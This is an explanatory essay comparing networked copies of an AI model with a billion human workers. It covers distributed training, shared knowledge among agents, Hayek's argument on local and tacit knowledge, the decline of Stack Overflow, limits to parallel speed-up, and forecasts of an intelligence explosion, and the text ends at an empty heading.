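### Training in distant places

Averaging after every step also requires very fast connections. For a model with 12 billion weights, a full set of changes at 16 bits each is 192 billion bits. A link that carries 2 to 5 billion bits per second would take 38 to 96 seconds to send it, and training takes many thousands of steps. The copies could average less often, but their weights would grow more different between averages.

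Google DeepMind's method for this is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Each copy, or learner, trains alone on its own data for a fixed number of steps. The system then calculates how much each learner's weights have changed, averages these changes, and treats the result as one large gradient for updating the shared weights. Each update also carries over part of the previous one, so that movement in a consistent direction builds up. The learners then continue from the new weights. Communicating so infrequently does surprisingly little harm. According to *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), two learners trained this way even reached a lower error than conventional training once the model had more than several billion weights.

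In the original method, every learner still had to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. The new method divides the weights into 24 fragments. At each step, the learners send one fragment to a central program and keep training while the program works, so each fragment is updated once every 24 steps. The program waits briefly for slower learners, then averages what it has received, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data. A learner that breaks down can rejoin later.

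This matters a great deal for very large networks. If each of 1.2 million chips fails once a year, one fails about every 26 seconds. In a simulation with that many failures, eight decoupled learners did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for conventional training, even when it could continue without the failed machines.

Douillard and colleagues also found that the changes from different learners were almost at right angles to each other, so they had very little in common. Averaging M such changes gives a step only 1/√M as long as a typical individual change, or a quarter as long with 16 learners. The researchers solved this by averaging the lengths and the directions separately for most of the weights. With 16 learners, this raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5 and on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6. Random noise in the gradients would also produce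 changes at right angles, so the angles alone don't show that each learner had acquired different knowledge.

The learners could also send much less data. Cutting each value from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's error by only 0.09 percent, while cutting it to 2 bits raised the error by 32 percent. At least three quarters of the original traffic was nearly useless, which is another reason not to measure how much the learners gained by how many bits they sent.

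With eight learners, models of up to 9 billion weights did about as well as conventionally trained ones. Sixteen learners did slightly worse in tests on a smaller model. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the announcement of the method, reports that the team trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 billion bits per second. In a simulation of eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 billion bits per second, compared with 198 billion for conventional training.

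So copies can pool what they learn even when they are far apart. But these learners stayed fairly similar, because they trained on similar data and updated part of their weights at every step. Copies that had spent months in different jobs would be much harder to merge. Douillard and colleagues tried several merging methods that other researchers had developed mainly for copies trained separately for a long time on different data. None beat simpler averaging in these experiments, but that is little evidence of how well any method would merge thousands of specialists.

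### New learning and old knowledge

Ideally, a networked AI system would keep learning while it worked, and each copy's experience would go into the shared weights. Researchers call this continual learning. The main difficulty is that a model has no separate place for new knowledge. Training on new material changes weights that older skills depend on, so a model that trains only on its latest work can lose earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

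In a model's original training, developers can mix all the subjects together, but working copies learn from whatever tasks they are given, which may be only tax returns for a whole morning. If the copies then averaged their changes, all of them could forget the same things. They could also absorb the same mistake, which matters because copies of one model already tend to make similar ones.

One remedy is to mix old examples into the new training. Another is to freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, which anyone can remove if it does harm. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) puts an adapter's capacity at 2 bits per weight or more. An adapter with 10 million weights could then hold about 20 million bits, as much information as someone would convey by reading aloud 22 books of 100,000 words each. That would be plenty for what one agent learns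 from its work. But if thousands of agents each had their own adapter, someone would still have to combine them, which would bring back the problem of merging specialists.

### Agents that share by writing

An AI model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so running agents share what they find much as people do, by sending messages and keeping files. Copies of one model have a large advantage over people, though, because they can understand each other without first spending years in school or learning a specialist's vocabulary.

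Giving one agent's whole context to a hundred new agents is easy, but merging the different things they learn afterward is much harder. There is no simple way to average their contexts, so someone has to combine them as text, and each agent has to read the result.

A billion agents would write too much for each of them to read it all. If each wrote one 250-word note a day, a day's notes would total about 330 billion tokens. An agent that read 10,000 tokens per second, far faster than a person can, would need just over a year to read them. The agents would therefore need summaries, search tools or specialists, as human organisations do.

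Written notes can also lose detail and go out of date. In AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents work alongside each other, agents leave lessons and handoff notes for later versions of themselves. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how the notes lose detail when agents compress their experience, and how writing more notes doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5.4, one of the models in the Village, wrote that staleness "bends shared understanding for everyone who reads it later". Chat can be unreliable too. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave teams of 3 to 20 agents tasks that took 50 or more rounds, and the agents often misunderstood each other or lost track of their shared plan.

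A group can nevertheless preserve knowledge that none of its members remembers. *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026) studied groups of three agents that kept nothing in their context from one turn to the next. The agents could send messages and use a shared text store, but the store steadily decayed, so they had to keep rereading and rewriting whatever they wanted to save. Without being told how, they divided up the work and developed ways of managing the store. But much of what they preserved consisted of invented worlds and myths, so it is hard to say how well they would have preserved facts.

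### Two hundred agents in one world

Agents can also learn from each other without exchanging messages. In *MusicSwarm*, Buehler (2025) had identical copies of a model with frozen weights compose long pieces of music. Agents working on individual bars responded to musical signals that others had left. Biologists call this stigmergy, and ants use it when they follow each other's scent trails.

In August 2026, Buehler and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Subhadeep Pal and Fiona Wang, published a much larger experiment called SwarmWorld. The Vietnamese news site Soha describes a simulated land of 72 by 54 squares that suffered from droughts, storms and pollution. In it, 200 agents with no assigned roles had to gather materials such as chitin and seaweed, build devices and write programs to control them. The aim was to make the land more resilient. The researchers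 compared four conditions:

| Condition | What the agents could share |
|---|---|
| Full culture | Messages, notes, lessons, goods and changes to each other's control programs |
| No communication | No messages, notes, lessons or trade, but they could inspect devices and copy their programs |
| No explicit culture | Only physical changes, such as a new machine or a shrinking resource |
| Isolated search | Nothing, with 100 agents each in a separate world |

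For one test, the researchers removed all the agents and exposed the machines they had built to a series of disasters. The score measured how well the machines kept working without anyone to repair them. In the shared world without explicit culture, agents could not exchange messages or copy programs, but they could see what others had built and add to it. That world scored 0.0446 on average, 25 percent more than the 0.0356 from isolated search.

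This is a modest gain for a world with many builders over worlds with one builder each, but the researchers made the comparison demanding by using the best of the hundred isolated results on each measure. Isolated search also remained competitive at producing the single best device, according to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026). The researchers describe a "bounded form of swarm advantage" (quoted in Downes, *SwarmWorld*, 2026). Interaction helped most when the agents had to build and maintain many technologies together, and less when the goal was one record-breaking object. A hard problem could be of either kind, needing hundreds of parts that fit together or one unusual idea.

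Where agents could copy technology, they mostly began reusing it after seeing a device rather than hearing about it. One agent built a chitin device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another didn't need an explanation, because it could copy the working program. It raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed the program in a new device to compare the two.

The agents also specialised without instructions. Some explored, while others stayed near the machines to build and maintain them. In the passages Downes quotes, the mature society consisted of clusters of agents and technologies, with a few local hubs and a few links between clusters. This structure is closer to the partly connected groups in the totem game than to a crowd in which everyone knows everything at once.

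## Knowledge that is scattered among people and never written down

Copies of an AI model can share only what at least one of them has learned. They learn mostly from text, and people leave much of what they know unwritten. Some of it is too local or short-lived to be worth recording, and some can't be put into words. A billion people working on one problem would bring all of this unwritten knowledge with them.

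### Hayek's case against a central planner

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic reasons why no single mind can gather what a society knows in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He was arguing against economists who thought a planning board with enough information could run a whole economy.

Hayek's premise was that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing about opportunities that may be gone next week. Hayek thought that knowing about an idle machine could be as useful to society as knowing a better technique, even though it isn't knowledge of a general law.

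This kind of knowledge also changes constantly, so even a perfect report of it may be useless within days. A factory can't run on one fixed plan because people have to make new decisions every day, for example when one supplier fails to deliver and another steps in.

The people who have the knowledge also can't fully report it to a central authority. The authority would have to work from statistics, which statisticians compile by lumping together things that differ in location or quality. A baker can't learn from a national coal total that the nearest heap is wet. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to make the decision.

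That person knows very little about the rest of the economy, but prices make up for much of this. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and people who use tin start to economise without needing to know why. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, so the people who use those also adjust. Tens of thousands of people end up doing roughly the right thing, although perhaps only a handful know what happened.

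Hayek granted that a single mind with all the information could conceivably find the same solution as a market, although he thought it would still have to give each resource a number much like a price, because it couldn't rework the whole plan after every small change. He also granted that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge available. His argument is therefore much weaker against an AI system trying to prove a theorem than against one trying to run a city.

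### What people cannot put into words

Hayek's shipper could tell someone about the half-empty ship, but other knowledge is harder to share even when its owner is willing and has time. In *The Tacit Dimension*, Michael Polanyi started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell", and people now call such knowledge tacit.

A nurse who has looked after surgical patients for twenty years might call a doctor to see a man whose pulse, temperature and blood pressure are all normal. If the doctor asked why, she might say that the man looks grey and has gone quiet. A trainee who used that as a rule would also call the doctor for many patients who are only tired. The nurse can tell how grey is too grey because she has seen thousands of patients and found out what happened to them afterwards. Her note in the file might say "pale, doctor informed", so a model that had read every hospital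 file in the world would still lack the judgement behind that note.

Trainees pick up some of this judgement by working next to her. Polanyi, who was a chemist before he became a philosopher, thought that science also depends on tacit knowledge, such as inherited practices. A published method often leaves out something that everyone in the laboratory knows how to do. If Polanyi was right, Hayek conceded a little too much when he said that experts could command all the best scientific knowledge.

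### What AI can record

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI able to do all the cognitive work people do would undermine much of Hayek's case. Such AI could turn local knowledge into something a company can store and copy, and could process far more of it than any human manager.

A model can learn a skill from examples even if nobody can explain the skill. If a hospital filmed its patients and recorded what happened to them, a model might learn which kind of greyness in a patient's skin is dangerous without a nurse having to describe it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that Walmart's head office can use detailed sales data to spot things that once only a local shopkeeper would have known. Even before modern AI, in the 1980s, the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free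 samples.

They put the argument into a model of a company with a head office and N branches, such as cafés. As long as only the local managers can hold the local knowledge, the company does better if they control their own branches, as Hayek would expect. Once the knowledge can move, central control is sure to do better if

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

Here K is the number of branches head office can track, λ is the factor by which coordination raises the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of that value a manager could produce without head office. With 100 branches and an α of 0.2, λ must exceed 12 if head office can track only ten branches, but it need only exceed 1.2 if AI lets head office track all 100.

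Hayek's premises don't all fare equally well:

| Hayek's premise | What AI changes | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Much useful knowledge is local | Cameras, sensors and sales records capture more of it | Rare situations with little data, and unusual personal tastes |
| It changes constantly | Software can process new data as they arrive | Someone or something still has to notice the change, and distant signals take time |
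| People cannot fully report it | Models can learn from examples and don't need to lump everything into totals | Whatever no device records, including much of what people learn by touch |
| Prices coordinate people without a centre that knows everything | One system can follow many more of the details | Prices also reward people for using what they know |

The last row is the hardest for AI to change. Hayek says little about lying, but he notes that society can use a person's local knowledge only if that person makes the decision or gives "active coöperation". Suppose a café manager has more flour than she needs. If head office cuts the budgets of branches with spare stock, she has a reason to keep quiet about the flour. In a market she could sell it, and nobody would need an honest report from her. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention such conflicts of interest only briefly, as one cause of distorted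 information inside firms. A more capable model wouldn't remove her reason to hide the flour, though better records would make it harder to hide.

Copies of an AI with a common goal would have no such reason to mislead each other, but they would face this difficulty when they needed something from people. The thought experiment avoids it for the billion people, because none of them can choose not to share.

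Goldfarb's reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, questions whether power would move to the centre. Head offices have tacit knowledge too, for example about marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions are already in the franchise manual. AI could give the owner of a single restaurant the skills of a head office. The two sides disagree about who would use the knowledge, but both expect advanced AI to absorb much of what only people used to know.

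### A rival made out of human knowledge

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) describe a language model as a product of human conversation and writing, with "every parameter a compressed residue of communicative exchange". They therefore think it is a mistake to compare an AI system with a billion people as if the two were separate. They place AI in a series with language, writing and bureaucracy, each of which let people think together in a new way. Sumerian grain accounting worked even though the scribes who kept the accounts did not understand what the system did for the economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next advance to come from mixed groups of people and AI agents.

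If AI models get their abilities from human work, the people who did that work deserve some of the credit for an AI system's success. But this doesn't settle whether the system or a billion people would do better. A student can surpass a teacher, and models can also learn from sources other than human text. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get around a shortage of good human data by training models on data from the models' own interactions with simulations and the real world.

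The residue of "communicative exchange" doesn't include the nurse's judgement, because people never communicated it in words. As long as models depend on what people write, it matters whether people keep writing.

### The decline of Stack Overflow

Programmers have asked and answered questions in public on Stack Overflow since 2008, and developers have trained language models on the results. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) reports that weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 within six months of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. Activity fell by 25 percent relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, where ChatGPT was harder to use, and to mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was still bad at mathematics. The site lost good posts as well as bad ones, since experts cut back about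 as much as beginners and the votes that posts received hardly changed.

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2.3 million questions about 30 programming languages and found that the decline had continued. By November 2025, the number of questions was about 80 percent below what the earlier trend predicted. Languages with the most existing material generally had the largest declines, as one would expect if people were turning to AI for the languages it had the most material to learn from. In a sample of Python questions, the share of advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent, while the share of basic ones fell from 33 to 7 percent.

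The number of advanced questions seems to have fallen too, even though their share rose. If the site would otherwise have received 100 questions, 15 of them advanced, an 80 percent drop leaves 20, of which about 11 are advanced. This calculation is rough because it combines a figure for 30 languages with one for Python.

AI may not be responsible for the whole decline. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow had already been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) describes a sister site for developers on the Ethereum blockchain, where questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. But the site's most established members had begun to leave earlier, and their share of accepted answers fell from 53.5 percent in 2020 to 10.9 percent in 2022.

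*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) shows how easily such trends can mislead. The researchers compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice with 90 hobby communities, over the six months after ChatGPT's release and the same months a year earlier. Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1 percent, and the researchers could rule out a fall of more than 3.4 percent. They then repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found apparent effects as large as those in published studies. Communities built around idle curiosity shrank by 18 percent, but they had already been shrinking at that rate.

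But Stack Overflow lost a third of its weekly posts in half a year, which a gradual trend can't easily explain, and early chatbots were good at programming. AI probably sped up a decline that had already begun there, while people on Reddit kept asking each other about leases and illnesses, at least at first.

Some of the missing questions would have repeated ones already asked many times, so losing them does little harm. Losing the others matters more, because when a programmer solves a problem with a chatbot, the conversation belongs to the company that runs it, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note. The public store of answers could therefore shrink while the company's private one grows. That would improve the AI system's position relative to people, but partly by leaving people less informed.

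### Knowledge collapse

In theory, the loss could reinforce itself. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a society in which good decisions require both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case, and people acquire the two together. In an example from *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis learns about the patient and adds a little to medical knowledge. If an AI agent supplies the diagnosis, the patient may do just as well or better, but that addition to medical knowledge is lost.

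No single doctor has much reason to care about that loss, so doctors make less effort. General knowledge then shrinks, which makes cases harder to interpret and effort less rewarding. In the model, society can settle at either a high level of knowledge or none at all, but once the AI's advice is accurate enough, it can only settle at none. More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, and the economists consider making its advice less precise. Better pooling of people's discoveries always helps, so an AI system that spread them widely could offset some of the damage.

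The collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply when AI helps them, and nobody has shown that they do so across a whole society. In an extension of the model where AI can produce new knowledge but can't fully replace human effort, general knowledge falls to a low level instead of zero. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, so it has no older people who could pass on what they know.

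Older people can only do that if there are younger people to learn from them. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, worries that AI will let senior workers manage without juniors. In his model, firms automate too many of the early-career tasks through which beginners acquire tacit knowledge. The nurse's judgement could disappear this way even if she was happy to teach it.

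Models that learn from their own output pose a different danger. When developers retrain a model on text that earlier versions wrote, rare material tends to drop out first, according to *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026). Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study a similar loop that runs through people. An AI system averages what people believe, people adjust their beliefs to its answer, and the system then learns from the adjusted beliefs. Its answer a changes according to

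a(t + 1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) m(t)

where m is a weighted average of people's current beliefs and ρ lies between 0 and 1. If ρ is small, the system updates quickly, and people soon get their own opinions back as if they were independent confirmation. A large group whose members mostly listen to each other then counts for even more than it did before. When updating is too fast, almost no way of weighting people's beliefs reliably improves on having no AI at all.

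In the model, several local systems, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, do better. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic, because an error about one subject can spread to others. The same could happen with any networked AI system that keeps learning from its users. But people in the model receive no new evidence after the start, so the danger should be smaller in fields where experiments keep correcting mistakes.

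## How far more workers speed up one problem

Adding workers doesn't always get a job done sooner, even when they all know everything they need. A thousand people can dig a long trench far faster than one person can, but they can't dig a narrow well much faster, because only one or two of them fit at the bottom. Even if a billion workers shared their knowledge perfectly and never disagreed, their speed advantage over one person would depend on how the parts of the problem depended on each other.

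### Steps that have to wait for other steps

The computer designer Gene Amdahl described the basic limit in 1967, when engineers were debating how much a program would gain from running on many processors. If workers can divide a share p of a job among themselves and the remaining steps have to follow one another, N workers finish faster than one worker by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

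Suppose a job would take one person 1,000 days, and 99.9 percent of it can be divided among workers. A billion workers would get through the divisible 999 days of work in less than a tenth of a second, but the remaining day of work can't be divided and would still take a day. They would finish about 1,000 times faster than one person. Ten thousand workers would finish 909 times faster, so adding the other 999,990,000 would increase the speedup by only a tenth. The job's serial depth, the longest chain of steps that workers must carry out one after another, limits the speedup.

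In science, far more than 0.1 percent of the work may have to wait. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies Amdahl's formula to research in which AI does 40 percent of the work 90 times faster. The whole project then goes only about 1.65 times as fast, and infinitely fast AI would raise that to 1.67. In the economist Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the gain likewise depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are.

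An AI system has one advantage here over a billion people, because faster workers also shorten the steps that nobody can divide. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), estimates that today's AI works about ten times as fast as a human, and that an automated researcher who also worked nights and weekends would do roughly 50 times as much in a week. A billion workers that fast would finish the 1,000-day job 50,000 times as fast as one human. But if half of the last day was an experiment that nobody could hurry, they would be only about 1,960 times as fast.

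Extra workers are much more useful when the job can grow. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) notes that John Gustafson answered Amdahl in 1988 by scaling up the problem instead of shrinking the time. In 1,000 days, a billion workers could spend one day on steps that must be done in order and 999 days on work they can share, doing almost a billion times as much as one person. That is the right comparison for testing a billion chemicals as possible drugs, but Amdahl's version, in which the size of the problem is fixed, is usually closer for a single theorem.

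### The cost of coordination

Amdahl's formula also leaves out the extra work that dividing a task creates. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because busy staff have to train the newcomers and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* summarises Brooks's law as communication overhead that grows with the square of the team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to communicate, while a billion form about 500 quadrillion.

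Time spent talking to colleagues can quickly cancel the benefit of adding people. If everyone in a team spends one minute of an eight-hour day talking to each colleague, output peaks at about 240 people, who together do as much work as 120 people who never talk. In a team of 481, talking takes up the whole day and no work gets done. For output to peak at a billion people, each pair could spend no more than 14 millionths of a second a day talking.

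Organisations reduce the burden of communication by making sure that most people never need to talk to each other. With ten people under each manager, a billion workers need only nine layers of management, though every report passed up through all nine loses detail. The thought experiment removes this burden completely, but working copies of an AI model still face it.

### How fast a whole field advances

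Economists usually ask how much faster a whole field advances when more people work in it, which is a different question from how quickly they finish one job. The standard equation comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones (no relation to Benjamin's model above). Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives it as

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The parallelisation exponent λ measures how much is lost when many people work at the same time. In Jones's model it is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, an effect economists call "stepping on toes".

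At a given level of technology, N times as many researchers make progress N^λ times as fast:

| λ | Increase in researchers that doubles the speed | Speed-up from a billion times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 8 |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 63 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 32,000 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 2 million |
| 1 | 2 times | 1 billion |
| 1.4 | 1.6 times | 4 trillion |

Unlike Amdahl's speed-up, this one never levels off. A field has many projects, and some can nearly always use another person, so the exponent may be a good description of a field over the range economists have observed, but nobody has observed anything close to a billionfold increase.

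The value of λ is mostly an assumption. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might improve, used 0.7 in a 2023 model. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues measured research productivity by dividing a field's growth rate by its number of researchers, which in effect sets λ to 1.

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen steeply. Continuing to double the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite the same research for similar trends in agriculture and drug development. According to *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, overall economic growth has not sped up over the past century, even though the share of people doing research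 has grown even faster than the population.

These data can't show whether extra researchers hardly help or help a great deal while ideas become harder to find. When research effort and technology both grow at steady rates, the data determine only the ratio λ/β, where λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Setting both to 0.5 fits exactly as well as setting both to 1, but a billion researchers would be 32,000 times as fast as one in the first case and a billion times as fast in the second.

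Research is difficult partly because researchers have to learn so much before they can start. Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge in a 2009 paper, which showed that American inventors were becoming older at their first invention, more specialised, and more likely to work in teams. The burden is much smaller for an AI system, because every copy starts out trained. If the burden explains much of the fall in research productivity, AI workers could add more than human history suggests. But if productivity fell because the easy discoveries have already been made, AI workers face the same shortage.

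### Numbers against quality

Some problems don't divide at all, but everyone can have a go at the whole thing, and one success is enough. If each try succeeds with probability q and the tries are independent, at least one of N tries succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N

When q is one in a million, a million workers have a 63 percent chance of success, and a billion are practically certain to succeed. When q is one in a trillion, a billion workers have only a 0.1 percent chance. As long as N is well below 1/q, doubling the workers halves the expected wait, so the formula behaves like a λ of 1. Once N is a few times 1/q, more workers add almost nothing, because no one can finish sooner than a single try takes.

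Bostrom and Yudkowsky both think that no number of weaker minds can make up for the lack of a better one. For the chimpanzees in their examples, q is zero, so the formula gives zero for any N. Ho and Whitfill (2025) similarly remark in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, would arguably change little. A program that can produce any text has a q above zero, but q can still be too small to matter. If a copy had an even chance of getting each token of a 1,000-token proof right, it would write the whole proof about once in 10³⁰¹ tries, and a billion copies would still have almost no chance of writing it.

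However, the claim is wrong when q is small but not too small and people can easily recognise a right answer. If a brilliant mathematician solves a problem half the time and an ordinary one solves it once in a million tries, about 690,000 ordinary ones would together match the brilliant one. If the ordinary one succeeds only once in a trillion tries, it would take about 690 billion of them, far more than the billion people available.

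Being able to check the work partway through matters even more than the number of workers. Imagine a proof that needs twelve separate insights, each of which an ordinary worker has a 10 percent chance of finding. A worker who must get all twelve right before learning whether any of them is correct has a one-in-a-trillion chance of success, so a billion such workers would almost certainly fail. But if workers can check each insight as soon as someone finds it, 44 of them have a 99 percent chance of getting past each stage and an 89 percent chance of completing the proof in twelve rounds. This fits Bostrom's view that large groups do badly on problems without steps that anyone could check separately.

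The check also has to be very reliable. Suppose q is one in a billion and the check accepts one in every million wrong answers. A billion tries would produce about one right answer and about 1,000 wrong ones that passed the check. A program that verifies formal proofs is reliable enough to avoid this, but a committee reading essays probably isn't.

All these figures are for independent tries. Copies of one model tend to fail in the same places, so a billion of them are worth fewer than a billion independent workers.

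Instead of running more copies, developers can spend the same computing power on fewer, more capable copies or on letting each copy think for longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that making AIs smarter will often achieve far more than doubling their number. It points out that the best human researchers in some fields are hundreds of times more productive than their peers, despite only modest differences in brain size and education. Longer thinking helps where extra copies can't, because it lets a single worker complete a longer chain of steps.

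### Trammell's ceiling

If λ is above zero, the economists' equation implies that adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. At a λ of 0.7, multiplying the number of researchers by about 150 million would fit a year's progress into a minute. Trammell thinks this is implausible, and asks what happens if the tools available at the time limit how many researchers can be useful at once.

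He begins with the difference between making things and discovering them. Doubling everything that goes into a factory yields at least twice as many goods, because the added workers and machines can repeat what the original ones do. A research team that repeats another's work adds almost nothing, since two copies of a blueprint are worth no more than one. Extra researchers help only if they can find something different to do.

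His example is a robot factory that wants to make robots faster or more cheaply. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify a possible improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. The maximum speed of this process can rise only as technology improves. For example, an accurate simulator would let the engineers test many changes at the same time, and better robots might let them rebuild the whole factory quickly.

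Trammell argues that AI research has this ceiling too, because no company could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. A model with 10 trillion weights, even if each were a single bit, would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better after seeing earlier results.

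Trammell calls anything that allows more people or agents to work usefully at once "parallelization technology". Software that coordinates a team of agents is one example. In his model, the amount of effective research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together. Suppose, hypothetically, that today's tools allowed a million researchers to work usefully at once and that this number doubled every year. An AI workforce that started at 10,000 and grew tenfold a year would reach that limit in just under three years. After five years it would number a billion, but only 32 million could do useful work.

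What happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

| Growth of parallelisation technology | Result in Trammell's model |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research inputs | The ceiling makes no difference, and the standard forecast holds |
| Slower than research inputs, but faster than the technological frontier | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
| Just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before, but it does not keep accelerating |

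It is hard to deny that there is a ceiling on how much adding workers can speed up one problem, but Trammell says economists have barely studied how high it is. He believes that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of using many of them at once. If he is right, research has rarely come near the ceiling, so we can learn little about its height from historical data.

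Computing power could also cap the speedup, since AI researchers need chips for their experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a standard formula for two inputs that can only partly replace each other. If labour and computing count equally and computing stays fixed, N times the labour speeds up progress by a factor of (½ + ½N^−0.2)^−5. A billion times the labour gives a factor of about 30, and unlimited labour gives 32. These figures depend heavily on the exponent, for which Epoch AI knew of no good estimate.

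### What the forecasts assume

Several forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume much larger gains from extra researchers. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether AI could keep improving faster and faster on the same number of chips. They start with a toy model in which doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the number of papers they write. The papers make the software more efficient, so the same chips can run more researchers.

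Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes two months, and each doubling also doubles the number of papers produced per month. If each further doubling needs one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes 1.5 months, the third takes just over one, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. If each needs three times as many papers, the second takes 3 months, the third takes 4.5, and progress keeps slowing.

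Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson use a quantity called r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. For image recognition, they cite an estimate of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. They acknowledge that their graph of the outcomes ignores the diminishing returns from adding researchers in parallel, known as "stepping on toes."

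Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate that OpenAI alone could already run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models. They divide about 10 trillion tokens a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model generates on a day-long research task, and the result could be ten times too high or too low. Their forecast uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so doubling the research labour multiplies the rate of software progress by about 2.6.

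A λ above 1 means that each extra researcher makes the others more productive. For a billion workers, Chan and colleagues' value implies a 4-trillion-fold speed-up, which is too large to take literally. The value also contradicts the main text of their paper, where they say that additional researchers bring diminishing returns because they may duplicate each other's efforts. They don't argue for the value, which they averaged from Ho and Whitfill's statistical estimates for three areas of AI.

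Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers, and they acknowledge the method's weaknesses. A count of papers on language, for example, misses ideas that came from computer vision, which could make the returns look too low. The bigger problem is that AI companies were buying far more computing power during the same years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to chips, which would make the returns look too high. Ho and Whitfill try one simple correction, dividing all their estimates of r by three. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, well below what an explosion needs.

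Replacing the 1.4 with a more believable λ doesn't necessarily refute the forecast, because r is the ratio λ/β. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months. Halving both numbers would leave r unchanged, and the same acceleration would take about 32 months. If λ alone fell to 0.7, r would also be about 0.7 and progress would slow down. Halving both is easier to justify than lowering λ alone, because the historical data fix the ratio much better than either number.

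Serial depth remains a problem even if r is high. Ord shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time from one generation of AI to the next also keeps shrinking. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. Extra researchers could shorten these runs by finding more efficient methods, or could improve a model without retraining it from scratch, but no one knows how much time this could save.

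### Naam's criticism

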